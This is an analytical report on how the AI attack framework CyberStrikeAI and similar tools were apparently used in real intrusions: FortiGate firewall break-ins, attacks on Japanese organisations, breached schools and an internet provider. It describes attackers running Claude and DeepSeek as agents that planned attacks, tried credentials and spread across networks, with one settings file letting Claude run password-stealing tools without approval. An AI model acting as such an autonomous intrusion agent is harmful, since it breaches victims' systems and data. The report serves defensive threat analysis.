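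The README lists the program's features but not how often they work. Its author wanted people to use the program, and a listed feature may work badly or only with the best models. The closest thing to a performance claim is a badge reading "Top-Ranked Intelligent Pentest Project", but the README doesn't give the ranking, its rules or a score.

No independent test of CyberStrikeAI's success rate appears to have been published. Reports of real intrusions can't establish that rate, because investigators mostly hear about attacks that made some progress and can't always tell how much the agents did. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), Microsoft concluded that AI had assisted with parts of the attack on the internet provider but did not call it fully autonomous.

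In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a different framework, their own multi-agent ARTEMIS (unrelated to ARTEX), against ten professionals and six existing AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS found nine genuine weaknesses and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester.

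About 82% of the weaknesses that ARTEMIS submitted were valid, with nine real reports and roughly two false ones. This is a respectable rate, but somebody still has to check the results. A criminal has less need to check, since a false lead wastes only a little of the agent's time.

The study makes it plausible that a framework of CyberStrikeAI's general type can do useful work on a real network, and today's models are much stronger than those of 2025. But it is weak evidence about CyberStrikeAI in particular. ARTEMIS finished behind only one human and ahead of all six other AI agents, and the way a framework organises its agents may explain part of the gap between ARTEMIS and those other agents. A success rate for CyberStrikeAI would also have to specify the model, because the operator can change it with a single setting and the program could then perform much better or much worse.

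## Network traffic linking CyberStrikeAI to the FortiGate break-ins of early 2026

The earliest sign of an attacker using CyberStrikeAI comes from the FortiGate campaign of January and February 2026. Two companies investigated the campaign, but only Team Cymru mentions CyberStrikeAI. It examined one of the attacker's machines from outside, using internet scans and traffic records. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, read files that the attacker had left on a publicly accessible server.

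### What Amazon found

AWS found the attacker's files during routine monitoring. The files were unencrypted and included attack plans, configurations stolen from victims and the source code of the attacker's tools. AWS could therefore describe the attacker's methods in much more detail than victims' logs usually allow.

The attacker got in with commonly reused passwords, and AWS saw no exploitation of known or unknown flaws in the FortiGate software. A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, would probably have stopped most of the break-ins.

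CyberInsider describes an intrusion at an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region. After getting into the company's firewall, the attacker downloaded its configuration and probably decrypted the passwords in it with two scripts tied to a FortiGate flaw from 2019.

The total of more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries counts devices, not organisations. AWS found clusters of compromised devices that seemed to belong to a single large organisation, or to a provider that manages firewalls for its customers. AWS doesn't say how many internal networks the attacker took over, only that the attacker reached the account databases of "multiple" organisations.

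AWS infers from extensive working notes in Russian that the attacker spoke the language, though the notes aren't good evidence of nationality. The evidence about motive is weaker. AWS suspects the attacker wanted money because the targeting was indiscriminate and the methods unsophisticated, but it doesn't report a ransom demand or a sale. According to Risky Business' *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices*, many online commenters took the attacker for an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access to others. The attacker's interest in backup servers fits that theory, since ransomware gangs buy such access.

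AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools and automate routine jobs, but couldn't compile a custom exploit or work out why one had failed. The attacker's notes record repeated failures because the victim had patched the service, the necessary port was closed, or the flaw didn't affect the victim's version of the software. In a final assessment of one network, the attacker described the most important systems as "well-protected".

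AI mostly made up for a lack of staff. The attacker had so many custom programs that AWS would normally have expected a well-funded development team behind them. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said in CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* that AI let the attacker work at a scale that once took substantial resources and expertise. However, the programs weren't very good. Their comments merely repeated function names, much of the effort had gone into formatting, and they failed on unusual input.

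### Claude, DeepSeek and the attacker's own framework

AWS says the attacker used at least two commercial AI services but doesn't name them. One wrote most of the tools and plans. The attacker used the other for more plans when stuck inside a particular network. The plans included time estimates and expected success rates, and cited academic research on AI agents that carry out attacks.

Risky Business reports that two independent research blogs, Cyber and Ramen and Ctrl-Alt-Int3l, identified the services as Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek. The attacker used DeepSeek to write scripts for reconnaissance and for extracting firewall configurations, and Claude to assess weaknesses and run attack tools. In February, The Hacker News (2026) correctly noted that Amazon had not named the services, but in March it credited Amazon with naming them.

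Researchers also described the contents of an exposed server in Switzerland that held 1,402 of the attacker's files. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports that the attacker was using the HexStrike framework in December 2025. Within eight weeks, the attacker had replaced it with two custom programs. CHECKER2 connected to many victims' networks at once and mapped them. ARXON passed the results to Claude and DeepSeek, which returned step-by-step plans for continuing the attack. ARXON was built on MCP, the standard CyberStrikeAI also uses to call its tools.

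The attacker had in effect built a small AI attack framework of their own. CyberInsider reports that logs from one CHECKER2 deployment cover 2,516 targets in 106 countries. That is about four times the number of firewalls AWS counted, but Williams calls the 2,516 "potential targets", so many may never have been compromised.

The files also show that the attacker set Claude up to run attack tools itself, not just give advice. A settings file allowed it to run certain tools, including ones for stealing passwords, without asking each time. The file doesn't show how often Claude used these tools or how often they worked.

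### How Team Cymru recognised CyberStrikeAI

AWS published the internet address of a server that the attacker had used for scanning and exploitation. Team Cymru looked up that address in its records of open ports, the numbered channels on which a server offers services such as websites or email. A scanner builds such records by trying each port and saving the reply, which often includes a banner, a short text identifying the software. One port on the attacker's server returned the banner "CyberStrikeAI".

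This method can find an instance without logging in to it or seeing what it is doing. It misses instances that don't accept connections from the public internet. A banner can also be false, but an attacker would have little reason to imitate a program few people had heard of.

Team Cymru then examined network flow data, often called NetFlow after a common format. A router can record the two addresses, the ports, the time and the amount of data for each connection that passes through it, but these records don't include the content. Network operators often record only a sample of the traffic, so a short connection may not appear in the data.

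A company normally has such records only for its own network. Team Cymru says it can see "traffic between networks a defender does not own", which lets it start from an attacker's server and look for the victims. In this case it found communications between the server and FortiGate devices. It showed one firewall as an example but did not say how many the server had contacted.

AWS had already listed this server as one the attacker used for scanning and exploitation, so the contact with FortiGate firewalls shown in the flow data was expected. The new information was the banner, which placed CyberStrikeAI on the same machine.

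### 21 addresses in just over five weeks

Team Cymru also searched for other instances. Its published list for 20 January to 26 February 2026 does contain 21 separate addresses, and gives the date on which Team Cymru last saw the program at each:

| Location of server | Addresses | Last seen 23–26 February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 9 | 8 |
| Singapore | 6 | 1 |
| United States | 3 | 1 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | 0 |
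| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 11 |

The 21 addresses are a cumulative count. Ten had dropped out by 12 February, leaving 11 visible in the last four days. Nearly all the servers in China stayed visible to the end, while most of those elsewhere disappeared. Some of those that disappeared may have been short trials on rented machines, but others may have moved to another address or become private.

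The server locations don't reliably indicate who was using the program, because many of the addresses belong to cloud companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and DigitalOcean, which rent servers to customers in other countries. The FortiGate attacker, for example, spoke Russian but used the server in Switzerland.

The total is also not a count of attackers, since one person can run several instances or share one with others. Team Cymru ties one of the 21 addresses to the FortiGate campaign and doesn't report what the other 20 were used for. Some probably belonged to honest testers or people curious about a new free program. Team Cymru calls the growth since November a "sharp increase in operational usage", but the figures only show that CyberStrikeAI had been more widely installed.

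### Did CyberStrikeAI do the breaking in?

The attacker almost certainly installed CyberStrikeAI. According to AWS, the attacker controlled the server from 11 January to 18 February, and Team Cymru last saw the program there on 30 January. An unrelated tester is unlikely to have been using the same machine.

It is harder to tell what the attacker did with CyberStrikeAI, because flow records identify machines but not the programs running on them. If a server runs both CyberStrikeAI and a simple password-guessing script, either could have made a given connection to a firewall.

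Some evidence suggests that the attacker at least tried CyberStrikeAI on real targets. The program was on a server used for attacks, and someone who only wanted to look at it would have had less reason to put it there. The attacker had already used HexStrike, a similar framework, and had access to Claude and DeepSeek, both of which work with CyberStrikeAI.

However, the attacker's known tools account for every stage of the campaign. AWS found scripts for mass scanning, reading the stolen configurations and connecting to victims' networks. Its description of a custom reconnaissance tool closely matches CHECKER2. ARXON produced the plans, and free programs such as Meterpreter were available to steal passwords. CyberStrikeAI could also have done some of this work, but the campaign as described would have been possible without it.

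AWS doesn't name CyberStrikeAI in its report, although it had the attacker's own files and names several free tools it found in use. This is some evidence that the attacker didn't use CyberStrikeAI, but it isn't conclusive, because AWS doesn't name HexStrike or ARXON either. Williams and CyberInsider name the attacker's custom programs but don't mention CyberStrikeAI among the contents of the exposed server. That server may be the machine on which Team Cymru saw the banner, since both were in Switzerland. Even so, CyberStrikeAI could have been installed on the server without appearing in the open folder.

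An AI agent is also an odd choice for the initial break-ins. Trying common passwords on thousands of login pages requires no judgement, so a short script can do it. Having a language model choose each step would be slower and more expensive. An agent becomes useful later, inside the network, because every victim's network is different, and the attacker had ARXON for that stage.

Team Cymru stopped seeing CyberStrikeAI on the server about halfway through the campaign. The attacker was using HexStrike in December and had moved to ARXON within eight weeks, so they may have tried CyberStrikeAI in between and dropped it. This is a guess, and they may instead have blocked outside access to the console.

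An investigator with a copy of CyberStrikeAI's tool-use log could determine whether the attacker used the program in the break-ins by comparing its entries with the times at which the server contacted each firewall. Notes by the attacker about using the program would also help. Neither has come to light for this campaign, so there is good evidence that the attacker had CyberStrikeAI, but no evidence that they used it to break into any of the firewalls.

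### Headlines that went further

Team Cymru described a server running CyberStrikeAI as "targeting" a FortiGate device, and referred to "reconnaissance and targeting". It did not claim that CyberStrikeAI had compromised the 600 firewalls.

Several news reports said the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI in the break-ins, including The Hacker News, which wrote that it was used "to execute the attacks". TechNadu's *CyberStrikeAI Deployed in Over 600 FortiGate Attacks Targeting 55 Countries* also mistakenly described the 600 firewalls as 600 separate company networks, and it linked all 21 addresses to the campaign when Team Cymru had linked one.

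A brief in SC Media reported that the attackers had used CyberStrikeAI "in new intrusions", although Team Cymru had described the same campaign that AWS had. In a commentary for SC Media, Meinke called firewalls and similar devices the infrastructure that CyberStrikeAI "hits first". That treats one attacker's choice of target as a property of the program, which scans whatever its operator chooses.

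Other coverage was closer to the evidence. BleepingComputer's *CyberStrikeAI tool adopted by hackers for AI-powered attacks* opened by saying that the same attacker had used the program, which is probably true but leaves the purpose unspecified. CSO Online said only that CyberStrikeAI was "linked to" the attacker, though it mistakenly shortened Team Cymru's observation period to a single week in January. The security company NopalCyber had the most accurate wording, "infrastructure overlap".

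The weakness in these break-ins was an exposed login page with a poor password. A reader who believes that a new AI program broke into 600 firewalls may look for an equally new defence. Nick Harris, security chief at the publisher Assured, complained to Williams about "clickbait" that made AI part of the attack path, when the attacker had used AI to build fairly standard automation. The weakness remained common long after February. In October, Greig (2026) reported in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign* that another campaign had compromised more than 86,000 Fortinet firewalls and remote-access gateways in 194 countries, again with reused or leaked passwords.

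## An attacker's exposed server and the October 2026 attacks on Japan

In the FortiGate campaign, investigators could tell that CyberStrikeAI was on an attacker's machine but not what the attacker did with it. A server that came to light in October 2026 is much more informative because it held reports that the attacker's CyberStrikeAI platform had produced on the organisations it tested.

The server was one of three attackers' servers left open to the internet that Joseph C Chen and Bakuei Matsukawa examined for TrendAI, the business security division of the Japanese company Trend Micro. Trend Micro published their study on 23 October as *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026). The title refers to earlier findings of ARTEX on servers used to attack Japanese companies, eight of which had disclosed breaches, according to eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies*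 (2026).

Japanese organisations disclosed 607 security incidents from January to September 2026, compared with 594 in all of 2025, according to TrendAI's *Deep Research*. The CyberStrikeAI attacks that TrendAI describes took place in October, so they did not contribute to that rise.

### What an open server reveals

Attackers usually expose their files by accident. For example, an intruder may start a simple file server to copy a tool onto a victim's machine, then forget to shut it down. Anyone who finds the server's address can then browse the files on it.

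Trend Micro reports that the three servers held scripts and tools for reconnaissance and attack, lists of targets, results, logs and command histories. The target lists and command histories provide information that traffic records don't contain. A target list shows whom the operator meant to attack, including organisations the operator never reached. A command history shows the order of the work and often whether a person was typing, since people make spelling mistakes and go back to things they forgot.

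The CyberStrikeAI server also held a report on each organisation, all in the same format and each with an index of evidence. TrendAI concluded that these were "outputs of a structured process run by the platform" and not an operator's own notes, as quoted in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Because the reports link the platform to particular organisations, they were the best evidence so far that an attacker had used CyberStrikeAI and not just installed it.

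An attacker's files can also mislead investigators, because the operator may have deleted some of them and an agent's report may describe a weakness that doesn't exist. Even so, investigators can sometimes use such files to establish how much damage an attack did. Paubox's *AI agents complete a four day intrusion* describes a separate operation in July, in which AI agents compromised 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Investigators found the evidence in an archive of 1,395 files documenting the operation.

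### The 44 agents

The operator divided the work among 44 agents. According to The Hacker News, they covered these stages:

1. reconnaissance
2. finding possible weaknesses and checking whether they were real
3. exploiting the real ones
4. command and control
5. persistence, which means keeping access even if the victim restarts the machine or changes a password
6. copying data out of the network
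7. writing a report.

The Hacker News doesn't say which agents handled which stage. An average of about six per stage suggests that many had narrow jobs, such as checking one kind of software.

Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who used far fewer agents, 12 in total, to target organisations in 11 countries.

The range of stages matters more than the number of agents. The October operator had set up the platform to cover everything from the first scan to data theft, including the command and control that the FortiGate intruder's version probably lacked. It may have reached the later stages against only some targets, or none. The Hacker News gives a number of targets only for the stage of checking weaknesses.

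Trend Micro calls the case "AI-driven", but a person still had to set up the server, connect a model and decide whom to attack. CyberStrikeAI also lets an operator approve individual steps, so someone may have supervised the attacks as they ran.

### Fake login pages in Japanese

The platform could also produce forms and fake login pages in Japanese. A fake login page saves any username and password a visitor enters, so a staff member's mistake can give an attacker access even when the target's software has no obvious flaw.

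Foreign criminals have long struggled to write convincing Japanese, and clumsy phrasing often gave their messages away. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. The Hacker News doesn't report that anyone entered a password on one of these pages, so they are evidence only of preparation.

They also suggest that the operator chose Japan deliberately. The high share of Japanese organisations among the known targets is weaker evidence of this, because TrendAI was studying attacks on Japan and so was likely to pick a server with many Japanese targets. The same operator also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

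### What "validation activity" means

TrendAI found that the operator had carried out "validation activity" against at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes this activity a little more clearly, as vulnerability checks.

Many of a scanner's findings are false positives, so the tester or attacker next validates them by checking whether the suspected weaknesses are real.

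The agent can check for some weaknesses without entering the system, by sending a request that a vulnerable program answers differently from a repaired one. Other checks are already a form of break-in. For example, if the agent suspects that a database still has its factory password, the obvious way to check is to try that password. If it works, the agent has entered the database without permission, even if it leaves immediately.

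The Hacker News doesn't say how many of the 19 organisations the operator breached. There is a report on each one, but a report can also record that a check found nothing, so the number could be anywhere from zero to 19.

The count of 19 targets, however, is a minimum, because TrendAI included only organisations it could identify. A target may appear in an attacker's files only as an internet address rented from a cloud company. The agents may also have scanned many other organisations without finding anything worth checking.

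The operator's activity was concentrated in a short part of October, and TrendAI published on the 23rd. The platform therefore got through the 19 targets in about three weeks at most, or nearly one a day. One person could probably run quick checks on exposed websites at that rate, but would be less likely to write up every target in the same format with the evidence indexed, because this is tedious.

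TrendAI is almost certainly right to treat the operator as an attacker. An honest testing company would also give its clients such tidy reports, but it would be unlikely to take on 19 new clients within three weeks or to leave details of their weaknesses on an open server.

### Two operations with less AI

The other two servers belonged to operations in which people did more of the work. Trend Micro classes one as "AI-assisted" and the other as having "limited" AI assistance:

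| | AI-driven (CyberStrikeAI) | AI-assisted | Limited assistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's part | The whole process | Help with planning and making tools | Help with writing tools and scripts |
| Known activity | A short period in October 2026 | 24 days in August and September 2026 | At least six campaigns, January to October 2026 |
| Known targets | At least 19 organisations, mostly in Japan | AI services and a map server, among others | Network devices and WebLogic servers |

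The AI-assisted operator was partly seeking inference capacity, the computing power that runs a model. The campaign targeted companies' AI services to get large amounts of it at low cost, since an attacker who gets into such a service can run models while the victim pays. A framework with dozens of agents sends many requests to a model, so stolen capacity would be useful for further attacks, but the TrendAI findings reported by The Hacker News don't include such use.

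The same operator broke into a digital map server that still used its default login and stole land and business records, Windows passwords and email data. This is the only theft The Hacker News describes in the three cases, and a person led the operation.

TrendAI judged the operator who used AI least to be "experienced", with established habits for automating work and managing evidence. This operator attacked Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha devices at the edge of companies' networks, as well as servers running WebLogic, Oracle's software for business applications. The methods included exploiting published flaws and using passwords found in configuration files.

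TrendAI may have underestimated AI's part in that operation. Trend Micro refers to traces of AI in the operator's tools, but someone who uses a laptop to ask a chatbot for advice leaves no trace of the conversation on the attack server.

The three cases are ordered by how much the operators relied on AI, not by how skilled or dangerous they were. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* contrasts attackers who get "substandard results" from AI with sophisticated ones, for whom it is "a true force multiplier". On that view, the experienced operator had the most to gain from AI but had made little use of it yet. But someone with working scripts and a settled routine may have seen little reason to hand the job to 44 agents.

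### "Looking for unlocked doors"

TrendAI argues that AI has given attackers a larger workforce, but that the work is still "looking for unlocked doors". The types of door are the same as before, it says, though attackers can now try thousands at once.

The three servers support the first part of this well. A default password on a map server and published flaws in network devices are ordinary weaknesses, and Trend Micro says attackers still get in through outdated systems and faulty settings. None of the methods The Hacker News describes required an AI to discover a new flaw.

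Simple scanners could try thousands of addresses at once long before language models existed, but people had to follow up the results. The CyberStrikeAI operator's agents did that follow-up on at least 19 organisations. That is far fewer than thousands, although many more scans may have preceded it.

### What TrendAI could not establish

TrendAI found no evidence that the three operations shared an operator. TECH+ reports that all three had Chinese-language features, but this is weak evidence of a link because more than a billion people speak Chinese. Some of the Chinese text on the CyberStrikeAI server could also have come with the program, whose developer is based in China.

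The models the attackers used are also unknown. This is a little surprising for CyberStrikeAI, since its operator has to enter the model's name and the provider's address in the settings. The settings may not have been among the exposed files, or they may have pointed to a reseller that passes requests on to various models. Without the model's name, outsiders can't tell whether a major provider's safeguards failed or the operator picked a model with few safeguards. If there was a provider, it may still have a record of every request the agents made, which would help establish how many of the 19 organisations they entered.

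The full range of targets is also uncertain. Besides targets in Taiwan and Hong Kong in the CyberStrikeAI case, The Hacker News mentions organisations in Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia that appeared in the experienced operator's lists of WebLogic servers. The operator had located these servers but did not necessarily attack them.

### Who leaves a server open

TrendAI could study these operations in such detail only because their operators were careless. An operator who puts a password on the server and deletes files after use may never appear in such research. The experienced operator also left a server open, so carelessness doesn't necessarily indicate a lack of skill.

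Automated operations probably also leave more evidence. CyberStrikeAI saves its conversations and tool use by default, and this operator's platform wrote a report on every target, while someone working by hand may leave a few scripts and a command history. Researchers who find both kinds of server can say far more about the automated one, and they have more reason to publish their findings while interest in AI is high. This would make frameworks look more common among attackers than they are. But the most capable users of AI may be the ones who protect their servers, in which case the attacks researchers see would be cruder than AI-assisted attacks in general.

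Three servers are a very small sample. A Japanese-led investigation has found about 1,000 servers that attackers probably used for AI-driven attacks since October, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). JPCERT/CC, the Japanese centre that coordinates responses to computer security incidents, is tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most of the 1,000 hosted tools such as ARTEX. TrendAI's single CyberStrikeAI server shows in detail how one attacker used the program, but it can't be used to estimate how many others did the same.

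## Forensic records from breached schools and an internet provider

The server that TrendAI examined held reports on 19 organisations, but it did not show how many of them the attacker entered. Records from victims' own machines are better evidence of that. Two analyses from late 2026 use such records to reconstruct break-ins involving CyberStrikeAI. Kaspersky's, published on 2 November, covers educational organisations. Maniath and Jasmin's, which Microsoft published on 1 December, covers the attack on an internet provider.

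Security software on a server typically records each program that starts, when it started, and the command that started it. A command that a person typed looks much the same in these records as one that a language model wrote, so it is hard to tell how much of an attack the AI carried out.

### Educational organisations in Africa and Latin America

The victims in Kaspersky's study were in several African and Latin American countries. Kaspersky presented the study as the first detailed technical analysis of a real AI-automated attack on organisations, and said CyberStrikeAI played the key role, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026). The claim to be first is debatable, because the American security company CrowdStrike had described a campaign that used ARTEX the week before, and TrendAI had published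 its findings on Japan on 23 October.

Still, the Kaspersky case comes with an unusually full timetable of what happened inside a victim's network. This is the sequence that Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, gives:

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| The attackers break in "by hand" through a database server, then look around | About a day |
| They go quiet | Two weeks |
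| They install an implant, which secures its place on the machine and examines it | Two minutes |
| The operation maps the Windows domain | About five hours |
| A gap before the next burst of activity | A few days |
| The operation spreads to more machines, collects passwords and exports a database | Less than an hour |

A Windows domain is a group of computers whose user accounts are managed centrally. Someone with a domain administrator's account can log in to almost any of those computers and change everyone else's permissions. At a university, that one account could give an intruder access to student records, unpublished research and the payroll.

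The attackers compromised accounts of this kind three to four days after installing the implant. That was about two and a half weeks after the first break-in, including the day of reconnaissance and the two quiet weeks.

### Six busy hours

Coverage of the case focused on its fastest part. ebizLatam's *Kaspersky detecta robo de datos en redes educativas* (2026) reports in its headline that the data theft took less than 60 minutes. That figure is correct for the last step in the table, but by then the attackers had been in the network for more than two weeks.

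The steps Zorz describes after the implant arrived took about six hours in total, spread over three or four days. The attack was apparently on hold for more than nine-tenths of that time.

It may have been waiting for a person. The operator may have wanted to look over the map of the domain before choosing the next goal, or may have been busy with another victim. The attackers may also have needed an administrator to log in to a machine they already controlled so that they could capture the password, in which case a faster model would have made little difference. But if the operator caused the delay, an attacker willing to let the agents run unsupervised could have finished the same job in a day.

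During the two quiet weeks before the implant, the attackers had a compromised database server but, as far as anyone has reported, no AI at work in the network. An ordinary check of that server could have ended the attack before CyberStrikeAI became involved. Nobody made one, possibly because schools and universities often have few security staff.

The delay may have occurred because the attackers had a queue of victims, or because one group broke in and then passed the access to another, as initial access brokers do.

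### An implant with no AI in it

Zorz reports that the program the attackers left on the victims' machines simply executed the commands it received. The program contained no AI. A language model on the attackers' command and control server planned the next steps and generated the commands.

(CyberStrikeAI normally sends its requests to an outside provider, so the server may have hosted the framework while the model itself ran elsewhere. An operator with enough computing power could also run a model of their own.)

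The implant itself is no more advanced than those attackers have used for decades. With an older toolkit, it sits idle between commands while a person works out the next one. When a model reads the results instead, the intrusion can continue while the operator sleeps or works on another victim. The built-in command and control system that Ed1s0nZ had added by June makes this possible.

Defenders who search a compromised computer for AI software would therefore find nothing. They have to look for its effects instead, such as a burst of varied commands within two minutes of a new program's arrival.

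The implant depends on the server for every decision, so staff can stop the agent on a machine by disconnecting that machine from the network, which cuts it off from the model. Any passwords it has already collected still work elsewhere, and the implant may resume when the connection returns, so staff also have to change the passwords and remove the implant.

### Kaspersky's attribution

Kaspersky did not link the attacks to any known group, but it found signs of a Chinese-speaking operator. Zorz lists Chinese comments in the scripts, use of a Chinese online service, and command and control server restarts that mostly happened during business hours.

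The comments are the weakest of these clues. Some Chinese text could have come with the program, as it could have on the server that TrendAI studied. A language model may also have written the scripts, and models often write comments in the language of their instructions. The online service is slightly stronger evidence, because the operator or the agent had to use it during the attack.

The restarts are probably the best clue, since they reflect the habits of whoever maintained the server. They suggest that someone did so during roughly normal business hours in China. But Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia share those hours, and many people there speak Chinese.

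None of this is evidence that the Chinese state was involved. Zorz's headline applies "Chinese-linked" to both the Kaspersky case and CrowdStrike's, which concerned an espionage group with ties to China. Readers could easily assume that the Kaspersky case was espionage too, but Zorz writes that the two campaigns don't appear to be connected. The choice of victims is little help in telling espionage from crime, because universities hold both research that interests spies and personal data that interests criminals.

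### The first 13 minutes at the internet provider

Microsoft doesn't name the internet provider. The intruder came in through a custom application written in PHP, a common programming language for websites, on a Linux server that anyone could reach from the internet. The main events were these:

- **Start of the clock:** the first command that investigators could recover from the server.
- **About 7 minutes:** the operation begins querying subscriber records.
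- **By 13 minutes:** it has planted web shells on three more servers in the same network.
- **Afterwards:** it installs further programs, finds that direct connections to the outside fail, and within minutes sets up a relay through a neighbouring server.
- **Within a few hours:** containment.

The Hacker News reports that the early commands identified the type of server and the account the intruder had, then went straight to the parts of the application that handled its database. There the intruder found login credentials for the database. The intruder then read how the data was organised, counted and sampled records, and finally combined details about the same subscribers from several places. The records contained names, addresses, telephone numbers and identifiers for the equipment in subscribers' homes.

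The application was custom, so no public guide would have shown where it kept its database login. Finding the login meant reading the code, which would often take a person unfamiliar with it more than seven minutes. A language model can read a file of this sort in seconds.

Microsoft warns, as quoted by Decipher, that its timings "cover observed activity only" and leave out any earlier preparation. The operator could have spent days studying the application beforehand, or run commands that investigators never recovered. The seven minutes are therefore good evidence of how little time the provider had to react once the recorded activity began, but weaker evidence of how quickly the AI understood the system.

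For the same reason, the headline of Faisal (2026), *Microsoft Says AI Hacking Tool Breached an ISP in 13 Minutes*, is wrong about the timing. The intruder had already breached the server that ran the first recovered command, and the 13 minutes cover the spread to three more servers.

Even a response within half an hour would have been too late to stop the first queries, although containing an intrusion within a few hours is quick by most standards. Much of the defense against an attack this fast depends on restrictions already in place.

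Some of the provider's servers could not connect directly to the outside. This slowed the intruder by only a few minutes, because a neighbouring server could connect out and relay traffic for the others. ThreatRoundup advises limiting each server's outgoing connections to approved destinations and raising an alarm when a server starts forwarding traffic for its neighbours. Both measures would have helped here, provided they covered every server.

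ThreatRoundup also recommends that databases accept connections only from the application servers that need them. This is sensible, but it might not have prevented the first queries. The intruder used the application's own database functions, so the queries probably came from a server that would still have been allowed to connect.

### What the failed attempts suggest

The operation at the provider failed often, and how it responded to failure is the main reason to think an agent was at work. In a small example from Decipher, a probe of a database service did not get the needed response, and the next attempt used slightly different data and waited eight seconds for a reply instead of six.

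The change seems to have come from reading the result and guessing what had gone wrong, which is how an agent works. A simple script would have sent the same probe again or moved on to the next setting on a prepared list.

The Hacker News describes many more changes of this kind. After failed logins, the operation tried other accounts, service names and routes. It repaired one of its small programs, which sorted the results of searches inside the network, after the program failed to handle differences in spacing and capital letters. It tested another program against a simulated reply. After finding a way to place a web shell on one neighbouring server, it used the same method on others.

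A skilled person could do any of these things, but the pace and overlap are harder to explain without AI. Data collection, the spread to other servers and work on the relay happened at the same time. One person would struggle to debug a program while doing the other two, though a team or an operator running several scripts could manage it.

An operator could also have pasted error messages into a chatbot and copied back its corrections, much as the FortiGate intruder asked for advice. This would produce similar small changes between attempts, though with longer gaps. The pattern therefore makes an agent loop likely but does not rule out a person relaying the messages. According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft assessed that AI help sped up the cycle of failing and adjusting.

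The trial and error also gave the provider more chances to notice the intrusion. A burst of failed logins from a web server under changing account names is a well-known warning sign, whether a person or an AI is making the attempts. An intruder who knew the network well would have made fewer mistakes and left fewer traces.

### The console that the victims' servers contacted

The behaviour on the provider's servers could have come from almost any AI attack framework. Microsoft links it to CyberStrikeAI because the compromised machines contacted an outside address that hosted its console.

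This is better evidence than Team Cymru's traffic records from the FortiGate campaign. Microsoft had the commands run on the victim's machines as well, and those machines were in contact with the console's address during the intrusion, which is hard to explain innocently.

Faisal reports that the evidence does not establish a continuous command and control session throughout the attack, so the link between the console and the individual commands is incomplete. The operator may have run the whole attack from the CyberStrikeAI console or used other tools for parts of it.

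Even if a command is known to have come through the console, a model did not necessarily choose it. CyberStrikeAI's web shell manager has an ordinary command line next to its chat tab, so an operator can type commands there without using a model.

### From CyberStrikeAI to "Hounded"

In the month or so before the report on the attack appeared, the operator replaced the CyberStrikeAI console on the server with a modified version of ARTEX, renamed "Hounded". The provider's machines had contacted the server while it still hosted CyberStrikeAI, so Hounded was probably not part of that attack.

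One program followed the other on infrastructure that had already been used in an attack, the most direct sign so far of one operator using both. Decipher and others name CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX together because attackers have adopted both, but most of the evidence for that comes from separate attackers on separate servers.

Microsoft treats the change as the work of the same operator. Rented servers and their addresses pass from one customer to another, so someone else could have installed Hounded, but it is unlikely that the next customer would also have wanted an AI attack framework.

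The reason for the switch is unknown. ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI on 26 November, which may have prompted the switch if it happened that late. The operator may also have found that ARTEX worked better. The change suggests that attackers can use these frameworks interchangeably, and removing one from public sites may do little to stop an operator who can install the other on the same server.

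The operator might have renamed and modified the code, perhaps with a coding model's help, or might have obtained Hounded from someone else.

Microsoft says that Hounded does not by itself link the operation to other ARTEX activity. Anyone could download ARTEX, and very different attackers have used it, so having a copy is weak evidence of who an operator is. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published six days earlier, names six groups that have abused the program. In Microsoft's naming system, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese state groups, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. The other two have "Storm" names, which Microsoft gives to groups it has not fully identified.

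Microsoft has not attributed the intrusion at the provider to Salt Typhoon or to any other group it tracks. The target fits Salt Typhoon, which is best known for breaking into telephone and internet companies, but many kinds of attacker want subscriber records, including ordinary fraudsters.

### Seven intrusions that look alike

Microsoft found seven other intrusions that resembled the one at the internet provider. According to Faisal, two of the victims were a university and a business school. The others were a national railway, a retailer, a government body, a telecoms and payments company, and a hosting company that keeps many customers' websites on the same servers.

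The intrusions resemble one another mainly in how the commands were written. They used similar task labels and command patterns, and they showed the same quick cycle of trying, failing and correcting. The labels are the most telling similarity because software that hands out many jobs at once must match each result to its job, whereas a person typing commands one at a time has little use for numbered tasks. The labels make it fairly likely that all seven intrusions involved some kind of automation.

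It is much less clear which kind of tool the attackers used. Investigators could name CyberStrikeAI at the internet provider because of the console, but Microsoft has no such link for the other seven. Similar labels could come from CyberStrikeAI, another framework with the same conventions, or a script that an attacker wrote with a model's help. Two frameworks that use the same language model might also produce similar commands, because a model tends to repeat certain patterns.

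Those habits complicate attribution more generally. Investigators have long used an intruder's style, such as favourite commands and repeated spelling mistakes, to recognise the same person in different attacks. When a model writes the commands, the style may come from the model or the framework, which many unrelated people can use.

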